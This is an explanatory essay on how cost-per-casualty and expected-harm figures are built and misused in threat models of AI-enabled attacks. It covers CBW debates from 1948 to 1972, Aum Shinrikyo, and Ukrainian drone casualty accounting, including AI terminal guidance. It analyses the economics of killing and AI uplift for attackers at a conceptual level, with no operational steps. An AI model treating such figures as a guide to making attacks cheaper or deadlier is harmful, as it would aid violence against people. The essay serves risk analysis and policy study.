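# Cost-per-casualty estimates in threat models for AI-enabled attacks

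## What does a cost-per-casualty figure measure?

A cost-per-casualty estimate gives the amount an attacker spends for each person killed or injured. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use such estimates, along with forecasts of deaths or losses per year, to argue about whether AI will make large-scale violence cheaper or more likely. These numbers measure very different things. One is the price per soldier killed in the war in Ukraine, and another is the number of deaths expected each year from biological attacks planned with AI's help. The numbers appear in debates over autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action), in AI legislation, and in AI companies' safety policies.

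Any cost-per-casualty figure depends on a threat model, a stated account of who might attack, with what means, by what route and with what result. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) build their threat models from an actor, a target and a "vector", the sequence of events that turns the threat into harm. They could not model every combination, so they chose nine, favouring scenarios with historical precedent and keeping only those in which they expected AI to give attackers appreciable help. That is a reasonable use of limited effort, but it means the nine scenarios can't be used to estimate how often AI helps attackers in general.

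### Who is a casualty

A casualty is a person killed or injured, so the number of casualties in an attack can be several times the number of deaths.

Official definitions of "casualty" vary. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Personnel Casualty Matters, Policies, and Procedures* (2008) includes missing and ill people as well as the dead and injured, so a soldier hospitalized with a disease can count as a casualty. The UN human rights office (OHCHR), in its *Guidance on Casualty Recording* (2019), asks its recorders to define the term anew for each situation and notes that some recording systems cover only deaths. The office also distinguishes people killed or injured directly by the fighting from those harmed because they lost access to food or medical care. In armed conflicts it has generally recorded only direct deaths and injuries from weapons, largely because its staff can verify those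 cases one by one.

The rules for counting casualties can change the cost per casualty even when the events are the same. OHCHR asks recorders to aim for two further independent sources for each piece of information. A standard this strict leaves out some real victims, which raises the estimated cost per casualty. Whether the count includes indirect harm matters most when victims die later from lack of care rather than at the scene.

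### The accounting identity

The calculation itself is simple:

cost per casualty = (fixed costs + units × unit price) / (units × probability that a unit succeeds × casualties per success)

A unit is one munition or other item that the attacker uses up, and the unit price is what the attacker pays for it. Fixed costs, such as training, stay the same however many units the attacker uses. The formula divides total spending by total casualties, so it is true by definition and people can only disagree about what to put into it.

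Dividing through by the number of casualties splits the result into two parts:

cost per casualty = fixed costs / total casualties + unit price / (probability of success × casualties per success)

The first part is zero only if there are no fixed costs. The second part equals the unit price if every unit succeeds and each success causes exactly one casualty. It can also equal the unit price by coincidence, for instance if half the units succeed and each success injures two people. Otherwise, a weapon's price differs from its cost per casualty, and a headline that uses one in place of the other leaves out misses, crews and training.

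Cost-per-casualty figures for the same attacks can vary widely. In a hypothetical example, an army uses 1,000 munitions at $500 each and causes 50 casualties, 20 of them deaths. It has also spent $1.5 million on crews, reconnaissance and training.

| Costs the analyst includes | Total spending | Per casualty | Per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matériel only | $500,000 | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| Matériel, crews, reconnaissance and training | $2,000,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |

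The highest figure is ten times the lowest. The wider list of costs accounts for a factor of four, and counting deaths instead of casualties accounts for a factor of two and a half. Even the lowest figure is twenty times the price of a munition. None of the four figures is an error, but a reader who sees only "$10,000" or only "$100,000" cannot tell that they describe the same events.

Which costs to include depends on the question. Suppose the army's crews could use another 1,000 munitions with the same results and no extra spending on anything else. The additional casualties would cost $10,000 each, since the army has already paid for everything but the munitions, and the average over both rounds would fall from $40,000 to $25,000. In practice, crews tire and need replacing, so few costs are fixed for long. An article on naval air defence in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine,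 similarly argues that in military accounting generally, analysts should look beyond a missile's list price to everything needed to achieve the desired result, but should not count every cost. It warns in particular against attachment to money already spent.

The ledger's totals for spending and casualties also don't reveal the success rate or the casualties per success. They fix only the product of the two, at 0.05. Perhaps 50 munitions each hit one person, or 10 each hit five. A forecaster needs to know which to estimate how much a better success rate could change the cost per casualty, because the rate cannot exceed one and the possible improvement therefore depends on the current rate.

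*Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimates the cost per target struck, an intermediate step between unit price and cost per casualty. It uses Ukrainian air force reports up to December 2024 and a unit price of $35,000 for Russia's one-way attack drones. Around 90 percent of the drones failed to reach their targets, which brought the cost to roughly $350,000 per target struck.

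That tenfold correction accounts only for misses. The calculation leaves out crews, training and other fixed costs, and the unit price is a judgement, since the published estimates that the researchers cite run from $20,000 to about $80,000. The data also do not distinguish armed drones from cheaper decoys, so the true cost per target could be lower. Calculating a cost per casualty would also require the number of people injured in each strike, which may be none or many.

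The same CSIS study found that Russia uses these drones as much to saturate air defences as to hit targets, and the nightly salvos also terrorise the population. When the same spending buys several results, dividing all of it by casualties attributes the full cost to only one of them. Defence planners have a broader measure, cost per effect, in which the effect can be whatever the commander wants. Deptula and Birkey (2020), in *Resolving America’s Defense Strategy-Resource Mismatch*, recommended it over unit cost, which they considered a poor guide to real expense. Their publisher, the Mitchell Institute, promotes air power, and expensive aircraft are easier to justify when they aren't judged by unit price. Mouton, Bartels and colleagues (2022), in *An Enterprise Cost-Effectiveness Approach to Decisionmaking*, present the measure more neutrally, as ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis widened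 to compare alternatives across a whole organisation. Cost per casualty is the special case in which harm to people is the only effect that counts, so it is much better suited to an attacker who aims to kill than to an army with other aims.

### Two sums that are easy to mistake for it

The cost-exchange ratio compares what the attacker spends with what the defender spends or loses. Its best-known recent example comes from the Red Sea, where the US Navy fired $2 million missiles at $2,000 drones launched by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, a ratio of one to a thousand in the attacker's favour. The ratio does not count casualties, so it can strongly favour the attacker even if the defender shoots down every drone and nobody is hurt. In that case the cost per casualty is undefined, because calculating it would require dividing by zero.

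The ratio has critics even as a measure of how a defence is faring. CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* objects that it omits the value of what the missiles protect, in this case ships worth about $2 billion and a route that carried about 10 percent of the world's seaborne trade in 2023. In the Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor*, an army air defence officer argues more forcefully that the interceptor's cost should be compared with the loss it prevents. This seems right, though the loss should be weighted by its probability. A $4 million interceptor is a bargain if the incoming weapon would certainly have sunk a destroyer, but less obviously so if the weapon would probably have missed. The officer also accepts that firing such interceptors at $500 drones is unsustainable, so the ratio does help indicate how long a defender can keep going.

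The value of a statistical life is the sum that governments use to convert a reduction in the risk of death into money, usually to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. It does not measure what anyone spends on an attack. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* gives the standard derivation. If 100,000 people would each pay $50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $5 million to prevent, on average, one death, so the value of a statistical life for that group is $5 million.

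None of those people has named a price for being killed, and the EPA, the US agency that regulates pollution, stresses that it does not place a dollar value on individual lives. The value of a statistical life also changes with incomes, prices and politics. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, compared with $9.1 million for 2012. An agency can also decline to convert health benefits into dollars. Feldscher's *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (2026) reported that the agency would end its longstanding practice of calculating the economic value of health benefits when it sets air pollution limits.

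The proper use of the value of a statistical life, here $14.2 million, is to help a government decide how much to pay for a measure that lowers the risk of death. Comparing that value with a low cost per death does not show that killing offers an enormous return, because the attacker does not receive the $14.2 million.

### Expected harm

A second family of estimates leaves the attacker's spending out altogether. These estimates concern expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity, summed over all the possible outcomes and usually stated per year. Murray and colleagues break it into four factors:

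expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success

The harm can be measured in deaths, casualties or money. They chose US dollars for all nine of their cyber scenarios, though they acknowledge that a cyberattack can also kill people. In their models, the probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of each stage, because an attack succeeds only if every necessary stage does. If five independent stages each succeed 80 percent of the time, all five succeed only about a third of the time.

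An expected value is an average, so very different hazards can have the same one. A hazard that kills one person every year and a hazard with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people both have an expected harm of one death per year. The first would soon appear in historical records, but the second would most likely be absent from them for centuries, so estimates of it have to rely on judgement.

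To measure what AI contributes, an analyst needs a baseline, which is the risk or success rate without AI. Uplift is how much AI improves an attacker's prospects over that baseline. Murray and colleagues drew most of their baseline from statistics gathered before attackers had widely adopted AI, and had a specialist review each model. They then asked experts, and language models acting as experts, how the factors would change for attackers with AI systems of various abilities. They assumed that attackers had full access to a system's dangerous abilities, so their estimates leave out any protection from a company's safeguards.

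Uplift figures should be reported with their baseline. All else equal, raising the probability of success from 1 percent to 2 percent doubles expected harm, while raising it from 40 percent to 41 percent increases expected harm by only 2.5 percent, though both add one percentage point. Small increases also compound. If each of the four factors rises by 20 percent, the total slightly more than doubles. Murray and colleagues found a similar pattern in their results, where all four factors contributed to the uplift and none accounted for most of it. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and offer them mainly to help experts identify where they disagree.

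AI can affect both formulas. In the accounting identity, it can lower a cost, for example by doing work an attacker would otherwise pay specialists to do, or raise the probability that a unit succeeds. A higher success rate also raises expected harm, but the second formula includes the number of actors as well, which AI could increase by turning people who lacked the skill into capable attackers. The accounting identity omits this number because it describes attackers who are already attacking.

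Expected harm and cost per casualty can change independently. If ten times as many groups attack, and each spends as much and causes as many casualties as an attacking group did before, expected harm rises tenfold but the cost per casualty stays the same. If the price of munitions halves and armies buy no more of them, the cost per casualty falls but expected harm stays the same.

A fall in cost can raise expected harm only by changing what people do. A group with a fixed budget might attack more often, or someone who wanted to attack but could not afford to might now go ahead. The size of either effect depends on how many people want to attack, and on whether they were held back by money or by something else, such as lack of skill or fear of capture. A cost-per-casualty figure does not measure either of these, so an argument that cheaper weapons will lead to more deaths needs separate evidence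 about attackers.

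## Where did the argument from cheap mass killing come from?

The claim that a new weapon will make mass killing affordable for almost anyone is at least as old as the Cold War. In 1948, the American military writer Hanson Baldwin warned in the Saturday Evening Post that tiny, easily concealed laboratories could quickly amass enough biological weapons to kill a million people, according to a book published by ABC-CLIO. He was arguing that no arms control scheme could work against installations so small. The passage contains no price, and low cost mattered to him mainly because it went with small size, which makes laboratories hard for inspectors to find.

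The argument gained political weight during the Vietnam War, in which American forces used tear gas and herbicides. In September 1966, 22 American scientists wrote to President Lyndon Johnson, asking him to end their use and review policy on chemical and biological weapons. Some 5,000 colleagues later signed the letter. The scientists warned that such weapons could become far cheaper than nuclear ones and so spread to countries that had no comparable means of destruction. They were more immediately worried that using any chemical weapon would weaken the barriers to using the others.

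Vietnam also dominated the wider debate. *The Prevention of CBW* (1971), from the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, traced public concern about chemical and biological warfare (CBW) to accidents, scientists' protests and, "most important", the use of chemical weapons in Vietnam.

### What the UN experts concluded about cost

In 1968 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General, U Thant, for a report on chemical and biological weapons, and he appointed 14 experts from 14 countries to help prepare it. The United Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons and the Effects of Their Possible Use* (1969) contains two statements about cost that seem to conflict. In the foreword, U Thant repeated his earlier remark that countries could make these weapons "quite cheaply, quickly and secretly in small laboratories or factories". The experts concluded that the weapons "are not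 a cheap substitute for other kinds of weapon". Newspapers reported the second statement, and the New Zealand Press Association's *'Horrors Beyond Control Of Mankind'* did so accurately.

The two statements are compatible because U Thant was comparing chemical and biological weapons with nuclear weapons, while the experts were comparing them with conventional forces. The experts reasoned that no army could rely on chemical or biological weapons alone, so their expense would be added to that of the forces a country needed anyway. They allowed that the burden of acquiring, storing and testing such munitions might not seem excessive compared with that of nuclear weapons.

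A squadron of modern bombers costs far more than the bombs it carries, and the experts thought that organising delivery on a large scale could be economically disastrous for many countries. They put the cost of one plant complex for nerve gas munitions at about $150 million, before operating expenses. But they believed that any developing country could somehow acquire a limited capability, so they did not think expense would stop these weapons from spreading.

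### Nixon's decision

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, even for retaliation. The review behind this decision began under political pressure. According to *A Chronology of Events Relating to Chemical & Biological Warfare* (Guthrie, 2007), Defense Secretary Melvin Laird wrote in April to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that the administration would face growing criticism from Congress, and he proposed a study. The study ordered in May was to cover the threat, the military usefulness of the weapons and the options for arms control. Cost was one of several considerations in the order, alongside law, relations with allies and public affairs.

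On the day Laird wrote, the biologist Matthew Meselson, an organiser of the 1966 letter, was briefing senators in a closed session. The transcript is the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1969). Meselson later explained the decision in Scientific American's *Chemical and Biological Weapons* (1970). The United States had a large factory for germ weapons, he wrote, but nobody had ever produced a convincing scenario for using them. Their effects were hard to predict, better alternatives existed, and they added to military spending without replacing any of it. If the technology became established, though, it could pass into "many hands". Having such weapons would therefore add little to American deterrence, while their spread would threaten the United States along with everyone else.

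Meselson had campaigned for this outcome, so his account naturally emphasises the arguments he favoured, but it also covers the politics. A nerve gas test in Utah had killed thousands of sheep, and people had protested against the army's plan to ship outmoded gas bombs across the country. The Senate voted 91 to 0 to require a health review before any such transport or open-air testing.

The different treatment of chemical weapons suggests that fear of proliferation was not enough by itself to make the United States give up a weapon its armed forces still valued. Meselson thought that countries without nuclear weapons could make lethal chemical weapons too and threaten cities with them. Yet the United States reserved the right to keep producing and stockpiling them, and promised only not to use them first. Ease of spread was a good reason to give up biological weapons, but the armed forces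 hardly wanted those anyway. This limits the value of the 1969 decision as a precedent, including for the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has invoked it in the debate over autonomous weapons.

Cost was even less prominent in diplomacy. Britain proposed a treaty against biological weapons in July 1969. The preamble to its draft cites the growth of scientific knowledge and the repugnance of using disease as a weapon, but does not mention cost. A United Nations draft resolution calling for a convention on both chemical and biological weapons invoked the conclusion of the experts' report. That conclusion mentions cost only as something that would not stop proliferation. Journalists gave the theme more emphasis. Time's *Toward the Doomsday Bug*, written while Britain was campaigning for its treaty, called the easy availability of these weapons perhaps their worst aspect. The Biological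 Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972.

### The price per square kilometre

The most quotable figures associated with this period compare the cost of causing civilian casualties with different weapons. In a large-scale attack, the estimated cost per square kilometre is about $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons, $600 with nerve gas and $1 with biological weapons. Writers often attribute these figures to experts who advised the UN in 1969.

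The list does not appear in the UN report's chapter on costs or in its conclusion, where one would expect it. The experts wrote that comparing the effectiveness of different classes of weapon is hazardous and often futile, because an army judges a weapon by whether it achieves a military purpose, which cannot be measured by the area devastated or the number of casualties alone.

They did compare costs once, as the New Zealand Press Association reported. They put the investment needed over several years at $5 billion to $10 billion for nuclear weapons, and at $1 billion to $5 billion each for chemical and biological weapons. On those ranges, a nuclear programme costs one to ten times as much as a biological one, whereas the nuclear figure in the price list is 800 times the biological one.

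The list was in print by 1987. Jewish Virtual Library's *Chemical Terrorism*, a survey of the literature, takes the nerve gas and biological figures from a book published that year by Joseph Douglass and Neil Livingstone, who cited a 1969 estimate. The survey also notes that the book elsewhere describes chemical weapons as cheaper than biological ones. It is unclear who made the original estimate or what data they used. Livingstone and Douglass were not neutral about the threat, and had already used the argument's best-known slogan in the title of *CBW, the poor man's atomic bomb* (1984).

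The figures have changed meaning as they have been repeated. The Fountain's *Biological Warfare*, a magazine article, gives all four as the cost "to infect" a square kilometre, though conventional and nuclear weapons do not infect people. It also repeats a former arms control official's conviction that $10,000 worth of equipment would be enough for a major biological arsenal, a figure that covers only the equipment.

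Even in its earlier wording, the list gives a cost per square kilometre, not per casualty, and population density varies enormously between cities and open country. At the same cost per square kilometre and the same casualty rate, an attack on an area with a hundredth of the population density costs a hundred times as much per casualty. The casualty rate is also uncertain. Macfarlane (2005) describes estimates of deaths from biological weapons as extremely uncertain because they depend on simulations that use limited data.

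The $1 figure also cannot include the cost of a weapons programme. If a state invested $1 billion, the bottom of the range in the press report, it would have to spread that cost over a billion square kilometres, about twice the surface of the Earth, to reach $1 per square kilometre. At most, the figure is the extra cost of covering one more square kilometre for a state that has already paid for its laboratories, tests, staff and aircraft. It is irrelevant to a group that has none of those things.

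Outsiders could hardly have checked the missing costs in 1969. According to Guthrie, the New York Times complained that April that nobody had been able to work out since 1964 what the American government was spending on these weapons, because the research money was scattered through the defence budget under uninformative descriptions.

### What programmes have cost and achieved

Records of other state programmes are also patchy. Zanders (2000), in *The Proliferation of Biological Weapons*, noted that analysts can be certain a biological weapons programme exists in only a few cases, such as when a state has declared it or physical evidence has come to light. The available evidence does not suggest small budgets. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. The American programme had large costs, but it ended without being used in war, so there are no attack casualties from which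 to calculate a cost per casualty.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, is a better test of what a private group can do with money. It was rich, had recruited scientists, and wanted to kill on a large scale. By an often-repeated estimate, it spent around $30 million on chemical weapons. In March 1995 its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* (1996) reports eleven dead and more than 5,000 injured, about 700 of whom needed hospital treatment; later counts of the dead are slightly higher. Nine months earlier, the cult had killed seven people with nerve gas in Matsumoto. Its attempts at biological attack caused no known deaths.

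Whether this was expensive depends on who counts as a casualty. On the 1996 figures for Tokyo, the cost per death is more than 450 times the cost per casualty, whatever the cult spent. Counting only the dead and those who needed hospital treatment would raise the cost per casualty about sevenfold. How much of the programme's cost belongs to Tokyo is also debatable, since the same spending paid for the Matsumoto attack and for work that came to nothing. The cost per casualty of the biological programme is undefined because it caused no known casualties.

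None of these choices supports the idea that deaths rise predictably with spending. The cult had far more money than most violent groups but killed few people relative to its ambitions. According to *Chemical/Biological Terrorism*, however, a more competent attack on the subway could have caused tens of thousands of casualties. The episode is therefore much stronger evidence about how likely such a group is to succeed than about how much harm it would do if it succeeded.

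### Skills that money does not buy

Some writers had doubted the cheapness argument long before the Tokyo attack. Jewish Virtual Library's *CB Terrorism* lists more than a dozen works that describe chemical and biological weapons as cheaper, easier to obtain or otherwise more practical for terrorists than nuclear ones, and only two that doubt terrorists could carry out such an attack. In 1976, Mengel thought the limiting factor was combining the physical resources with technicians willing to kill thousands of people. Mullen argued in 1978 that terrorist organisations had never shown the necessary skills. Aum Shinrikyo had both the resources and willing scientists but still fell far short of killing thousands, which makes Mullen's explanation, or something close to it, more persuasive.

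The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has developed the fullest version of this view, drawing on the histories of state programmes and of Aum Shinrikyo. Much of the relevant expertise is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down, so a group cannot acquire it just by buying equipment and collecting documents. Teams often hold this knowledge collectively, so it also depends on how an organisation is run. Secrecy makes this harder because people who may not talk freely cannot easily correct one another's mistakes. Spending more can even make matters worse if it produces a larger, badly managed organisation.

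If this is right, a low price for materials is weak evidence about the cost of an attack. In the accounting identity, weak skills raise the fixed costs and lower the probability of success. Weak skills also undermine the inference that cheaper weapons lead to more attackers, because most groups were not held back by lack of money.

Leitenberg (2005) concluded in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* that officials and commentators had systematically exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism. He had been a member of the SIPRI team in 1971, so his skepticism did not come from inexperience. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* similarly criticizes policymakers for treating a mass-casualty attack as imminent despite a lack of analysis of who the attackers might be and what skills and resources they would have.

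The usual reply is that past failure does not limit what a later group could do. There have been few serious attempts, and a short run of failures is weak evidence. If ten independent attempts each had a 10 percent chance of success, all ten would still fail about a third of the time. Repeated failures by one cult are even weaker evidence, since they may share a cause that another group would avoid. Tacit knowledge can also become less of a barrier, as skills that once required years in a specialised laboratory become routine or available through better instruments and instruction. This is why researchers now run laboratory trials to see how much AI helps novices.

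Defence analysts have accepted parts of both positions. *Countering Bioterrorism* (2007), from the Washington think tank CSBA, concedes that some writers had overstated how easily terrorists could acquire and use biological weapons, and that many groups may not want to cause mass casualties. It nevertheless advises planners to assume that at least one group will eventually have the means and the inclination. That assumption is a reasonable basis for preparing hospitals, which have other uses if no attack comes, but it doesn't include a probability, so estimating expected harm would require further evidence.

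## What do the figures from the war in Ukraine show?

The best-documented cost-per-casualty figures come from one person, Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of the military that uses drones against Russian troops, equipment and industry. In March 2026 he told The Economist that "wiping out" a Russian soldier cost $878 in matériel (Mazurenko, *Wiping out one Russian soldier costs US$878, Ukrainian drone commander says*). In June his data showed an average of about $918 over the past year. Reuters, which published the second figure in *Exclusive-Ukraine's drone commander wants to cut Crimea off from Russia* (2026), could not verify it. The $878 figure has no stated period, so the two figures do not show that costs rose.

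Brovdi was a grain trader before the war and says he adapted the branch's accounting from his old business. He publishes far more data than most commanders, so his claim is unusually easy to check. But he also has reasons to advertise low costs. He wants to double the branch's share of the armed forces to 5 percent, and he told AP that he could strike seven times as many targets in Crimea if allied money came faster (*Ukraine's drone chief says push to cripple Russia in Crimea*, 2026).

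### Who counts, and whom they count

Brovdi's crews film every strike, and the branch verifies and logs the results. It reports only losses confirmed in Delta, the Ukrainian military's battlefield awareness system, so Brovdi says the real toll is higher (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago*). He is probably right that some casualties go unrecorded, since a soldier who dies inside a collapsed dugout may never appear on camera. But a man who has stopped moving on video may still be alive, and a second crew might hit someone who is already wounded. The published reports don't explain how the branch handles such cases, and the Ukrainian military does all the checking itself.

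Many reports describe everyone in the count as killed. Reuters gave the branch's total for the first five months of 2026 as more than 50,900 killed, or 337 a day, which is about twice the number of deaths implied by the branch's other figures. Ukrinform's *USF neutralizes more than 50,000 Russian invaders* put the total up to 31 December at more than 50,000 casualties, including over 28,500 "eliminated irreversibly". By 4 June, according to Pryamyi's *350,000 Targets Destroyed* (2026), the branch had recorded 53,477 irrecoverable losses, roughly the dead, and 46,605 medical losses. Irrecoverable losses therefore rose by about 25,000 in the five months between.

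The $918 comes from the same data, so it is most likely a cost per casualty, although Reuters called it the cost of killing a soldier. Deaths made up 53 percent of the branch's casualties in the June tally, so the cost per death would be nearly twice as high. The exact ratio is uncertain, because commanders quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Soldiers Are Increasingly Dying Instead of Being Wounded* say that up to 70 percent of Russian casualties are now deaths.

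Brovdi's casualty count may exclude light wounds. *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, 2026) describes the national total for drone strikes as soldiers "killed or seriously wounded". If Brovdi's branch uses the same rule, including light wounds would lower its cost per casualty.

### What "matériel" leaves out

Matériel means equipment and supplies, so the figure presumably excludes pay, training and care for the branch's own wounded. In the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones killing Russian troops faster than Moscow can replace them*, Brovdi says that for a pilot to make a kill, "a whole machine must work behind him", including surveillance and electronic warfare. Reconnaissance drones and jammers are also matériel, but neither Reuters nor Mazurenko reports whether Brovdi included them in his figure.

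Crew costs alone could change the figure considerably. ArmyInform's *Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026) describes Brovdi's "Standard-10", a goal of ten confirmed casualties per strike crew per month. A crew that meets the goal adds a tenth of its monthly pay and upkeep to the cost of each casualty, and a crew that inflicts five adds a fifth.

Other Ukrainian officers give higher figures. In dev.ua's *It costs up to $5,000 to kill one Russian infantryman*, Maksym Golubok, chief of staff of the Khartiia Brigade, puts the average at up to $5,000 and calls people his unit's most expensive component. He does not say whether the $5,000 includes the cost of people, so the gap between his figure and Brovdi's could reflect different accounting, different units or both. Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands the Achilles drone regiment, says a pilot needs at least 100 practice flights. He puts the cost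 of the drones for those flights at 2 million hryvnias and the cost of the whole course, including indirect costs, at 5 million, or about $120,000 at the 2025 exchange rate.

The branch also receives equipment that others paid for. Volunteers, communities and other non-governmental donors had supplied more than a million items by September 2025, including pickup trucks and satellite terminals, according to *Commander of the Ukrainian Armed Forces' Unmanned Systems Presents 100-Day Report* (Anisimova, 2025).

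Brovdi claims that his forces suffer one loss for every 400 Russian losses, which would mean about 255 Ukrainian losses over a year in which he claims 102,000 Russian casualties. That ratio may not last, because Russian forces have killed more drone operators by targeting the places where they hide, according to a paper by the analyst Justin Bronk that Forces News reported on.

### Does $918 fit the other totals?

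*Ukraine's drone commander says his branch killed or wounded 102,000 Russians* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports Brovdi's claims for the twelve months to June 2026: 102,000 casualties, 360,000 targets hit and 1.7 million combat sorties. At $918 each, the casualties would have cost about $94 million in total, or $55 per sortie. That is less than the price of one drone, which Brovdi puts at a few hundred dollars. Fedorenko's training figures imply about $480 for a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that the pilot steers through its onboard camera, usually into the target.

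Reconnaissance flights explain part of the difference. In the branch's first 100 days, 49 percent of its sorties were strikes and the rest were reconnaissance. In July 2026, 55 percent were strikes, according to *USF birds hit over 53 thousand targets in July* (2026). If the share for the whole year was between those two, the $94 million comes to $100 to $112 per strike sortie, which is still too little to buy a drone.

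Many of those strikes were not aimed at soldiers. The branch also attacks trucks, artillery, refineries and other drones, and Brovdi says his forces prioritise personnel in at least 30 percent of strikes. Charging the $94 million only to that 30 percent gives a believable sum:

| Sorties that share the $94 million | Approximate number | Matériel per sortie |
|---|---|---|
| All sorties | 1.7 million | $55 |
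| Strike sorties | 830,000 to 940,000 | $100 to $112 |
| Strikes on soldiers, if 30 percent of strike sorties | 250,000 to 280,000 | $330 to $375 |

Reusable drones could explain the remaining gap. A drone that drops a grenade and flies home uses up only the grenade and some battery life, so its cost per sortie is well below its price. Brovdi's first armed drone was of this kind, a commercial quadcopter with a grenade taped to it. He does not say what share of strikes such drones now carry out, and "a few hundred dollars" is imprecise enough that the figures can agree without them.

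The $918 is therefore credible as the cost of the weapons used in strikes on soldiers, but not as the branch's average spending per casualty. Fedorenko says his regiment's drones cost about a billion hryvnias a month, or some $24 million. If that is even roughly right, one regiment would spend $94 million in four months, whereas Brovdi's figure covers a full year for a branch with eleven combat units.

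Leaving out the cost of strikes on other targets is reasonable, since destroying a truck or a radar has its own value. Reconnaissance costs are harder to allocate because the same flight may find both a soldier and a truck. An analyst who assigns the whole cost of the flight to the truck will get a lower cost per casualty than one who splits it, even for identical operations. Brovdi has not published his rule for splitting such costs or the total he started from, so outsiders can check whether $918 is plausible but cannot reproduce it.

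### A different sum for the Shahed

CSIS avoided this problem in its estimate of roughly $350,000 per target struck for Russia's one-way attack drones, most of them long-range Shaheds. The estimate has only two inputs, the unit price and the hit rate, so a reader who disputes either can see how much it changes the result. The $35,000 unit price is the weaker input, because CSIS took the midpoint between the lowest published estimate and the commonly cited $50,000, and the published estimates all date from early in the war, before Russia had expanded its own production.

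Dividing $350,000 by $918 would not show how much more efficient small drones are, because the CSIS figure is a cost per hit, not per casualty. It also covers the whole cost of the drones, whereas Brovdi's figure appears to cover only the matériel used against soldiers.

The Shahed's hit rate has also risen since the CSIS data ended in December 2024. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Drone Strikes Triple in Effectiveness, Ukrainian Officials Warn* quotes Yasir Atalan of CSIS, who attributes the rise to larger salvos that saturate the defences, and to swarming and higher flight. In April 2026, according to KAS (2026), a German political foundation, 722 Russian drones got past Ukraine's defences and 595 targets were hit, up from 671 and 515 in March. All else equal, tripling the hit rate cuts the cost per target struck to a third, so the $350,000 figure applies to the Shahed as Russia used it in the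 first years of the war.

### How often small drones hit

Estimates for small drones vary widely, mostly because analysts count different things as a success. Jakub Jajcay spent six months on an FPV team in the Donbas as an international volunteer. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he reports that 43 percent of his team's sorties hit their target. Including missions the team had to decline lowers the rate to between 20 and 30 percent. Brovdi's totals give a rate similar to the higher figure. His branch hit 42 targets per 100 strike sorties in July 2026, and 39 per 100 in the period to December 2025. The agreement is mildly reassuring, since Jajcay is a critic of these weapons and had no reason to support Brovdi's figures. But the two rates are not the same measure, because a target can need several sorties and one bomber can hit several targets.

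Hitting a target is also easier than destroying it. The Polish research centre OSW reports that the accuracy of Ukrainian drones rose from 30 percent in 2022 to 70 percent two years later, but according to its *Game of drones*, an estimated 60 to 80 percent of FPV strikes fail to destroy their targets, largely because of armour and jamming. Armour matters much less when the target is a person on foot, so the failure rate against vehicles is a poor guide to the cost of casualties. Some writers assume a success rate instead of using a measured one. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, argues from unit prices that cheap drones would be worth buying "even with a 1-in-10 success rate", a figure chosen to look pessimistic.

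AI guidance is meant to reduce the losses from jamming, which by one estimate neutralised up to 75 percent of all drones on both sides in 2024. OSW describes software that recognises a target in the camera image and steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, so the drone no longer needs a radio link for that stretch. When OSW wrote, poor video still prevented accurate tracking in many cases, and the technology needed more work before wide deployment. Developers have since made progress, and Fortune (2026) relays a report that Ukraine has fielded an AI-enabled drone immune to jamming. OSW, Davis and Fortune all omit hit rates for comparable drones with and without such guidance, which are needed to calculate AI's uplift.

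That uplift has limits. A team that already hits with 43 percent of its sorties could raise its hit rate at most 2.3-fold, although better guidance might also let it fly missions it now declines. The estimated uplift also depends on the baseline. Russia has used drones guided by fibre-optic cable since the summer of 2024, and jammers cannot affect them either. They cost more and carry less, but an analyst who compares AI guidance only with ordinary radio control would credit AI with an advantage that armies can partly get from fibre-optic cable.

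### Points for casualties

Under Ukraine's ePoints programme, drone units earn points for each Russian soldier they kill or incapacitate and each piece of equipment they destroy. They exchange the points for more drones in an online government marketplace. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* reports that each claim needs at least two supporting videos. An infantryman was worth 12 points in 2025, and an enemy drone pilot is now worth twice as much as an infantryman. In the autumn of 2025, officials doubled the reward for killing or gravely wounding a soldier.

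The programme probably makes the count more complete, because crews earn nothing for a casualty that nobody films. It also gives them a reason to claim doubtful cases, and the government, which checks the claims, also benefits from high totals. Requiring two videos makes it harder to invent casualties, but it is less useful for deciding whether a man on the ground is seriously wounded, slightly wounded or pretending.

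The points also influence which targets crews attack. A crew that switches from trucks to soldiers causes more casualties with the same drones, and its cost per casualty falls if the analyst divides all its spending by casualties. The head of the agency that devised the programme says the points changed because Russia had pulled its equipment back and was sending small groups of infantry forward. The points and the change in Russian tactics could both have led crews to attack more soldiers, and either would make the trend in casualties a poor measure of technical progress.

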